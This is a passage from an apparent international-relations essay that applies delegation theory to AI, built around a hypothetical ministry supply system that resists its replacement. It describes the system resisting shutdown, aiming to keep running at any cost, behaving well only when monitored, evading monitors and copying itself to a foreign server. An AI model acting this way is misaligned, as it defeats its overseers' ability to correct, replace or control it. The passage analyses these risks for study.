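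Kapoor and colleagues share the state-centred tool view's wariness of treating AI as an independent actor, but they don't single out states. The institutions they want to reform include all the established ways people organise knowledge, work and government. They also want a wide range of defences against AI risks. Alignment would be only one of these, and society's resilience, now the most neglected, would become central.

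Resilience would help the ministry. If its staff could still order fuel by hand for a month, the old system would have much less leverage, whatever its aims were. But organisations change slowly, which may have delayed the system's adoption and would also delay its removal, because after eight years everyone's work depends on it.

### Servants who depart from their orders

An AI system could be more than a tool without being a rival to states. International relations scholars have considered a similar possibility for international organisations. They often treated these organisations as instruments of their member states until Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that they had power of their own and could behave in ways their members never intended.

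In *AI and the future of IR*, Toni Erskine considers what would make an intelligent machine a moral agent, one that can bear duties as people and formal organisations can. Erskine concludes that today's machines don't qualify because they lack "reflexive autonomy", roughly the ability to examine their own reasons for acting and change course. Erskine also warns that people who confuse the different kinds of agent will lose track of who is responsible for what in war.

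In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems to companies, which also pursue goals and aren't human, and tentatively argues that both might count as responsible agents under certain conditions.

Whoever is right, predicting what a system will do is a different task from deciding whom to blame. The ministry's officials can assume that the supply system has aims when they plan the handover, and still take full responsibility when parliament asks what went wrong. Calling AI an actor therefore doesn't have to excuse governments and companies. But the officials can't use a theory of responsibility to predict what the system is likely to do next.

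Delegation theory is more useful for that. Economists and political scientists use it to study what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work and wants something slightly different, so the principal has to decide how closely to watch it and how severely to punish it. Peter Feaver applied the theory to armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treated officers' obedience as a choice that depends partly on how likely their civilian superiors are to catch and punish disobedience.

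An agent that would gain 2 by departing from its orders and lose 10 if the principal caught it will obey as long as the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. This could explain why the supply system obeyed for eight years, even if its goals never quite matched the ministry's. It could also explain why the trouble started once the ministry had decided to replace it. Replacement is the obvious punishment for a disobedient AI system, so a system that is going to be replaced anyway has little to lose by resisting. Governments can offer an ageing general a pension and a medal to leave quietly, but nobody knows what would give an AI system a similar reason to accept replacement.

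The theory may also explain why nobody saw the trouble coming. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators seldom go looking for problems in the agencies they oversee and mostly wait for someone to complain, as firefighters wait for an alarm. Units that always got their fuel on time had no reason to complain, so legislators would have had no warning.

An AI agent is in some ways easier to manage than an officer. Its owner can test copies of it in thousands of imaginary situations before giving it any authority, and can retrain it if the results are bad. But scholars who use delegation theory have to assume what the agent wants, and they usually base their assumptions on people, who want promotion, money or an easier life. As with insider threats, the theory fits less well when the agent wants something no employee would.

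A security scholar could adopt delegation theory and keep most of their existing assumptions. The state would still be the principal and would still compete with other states. The scholar would only have to stop assuming that the state's AI always does what the state wants. Scholars who use the theory stopped making that assumption about armies long ago.

### What drops out

If scholars treat AI purely as a product of state behaviour, they leave out the system's aims, its responses to safeguards, any bargaining with it, and failures inside a single firm in peacetime.

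The aims matter most in the ministry's case. Suppose one supply system aims only to keep the forces supplied, while another aims to keep running at any cost. Only the first would give way to a successor it judged better. Yet both could have the same owner, budget, orders and foreign rivals, so an analyst who looked only at states couldn't tell them apart. Even Kreps, whose definition of AGI includes autonomous planning, assumes that the plans serve the system's owner.

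Safeguards then look more dependable than they are. If the ministry adds a program to monitor the old system, a state-centred analyst will record an increase in safety, even though the system might behave well only where it is monitored, or look for a way around the monitor, as OpenAI's agents did with their restrictions.

Treating AI as a product of state behaviour leaves out bargaining with the AI itself, because this approach assumes that only states can make deals. But a ministry might negotiate with its own system, or the system might offer its services to a foreign government. An analyst who shared this assumption and found a copy of the system on a foreign server would probably look for a foreign spy, even if the system had copied itself there.

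A company can also lose control of an AI system when no war is likely and no foreign competitor is close. Removing the rival states, as the counterfactual test does, would change very little in that case. The explanation would lie in details such as who read an alert and whether they understood it. A state-centred scholar could reply that the government should have regulated the company. That may be true, but governments could have regulated almost anything, so the reply doesn't explain why this company failed and another didn't.

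Scholars could deal with failures inside firms by counting companies as actors, as some race models already do. The other three omissions are harder to separate. Nobody can work out how a system will respond to a safeguard, or what deal it would accept, without some idea of its aims. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to identify these aims, so a scholar who put them back into the theory would have to rely partly on guesswork.
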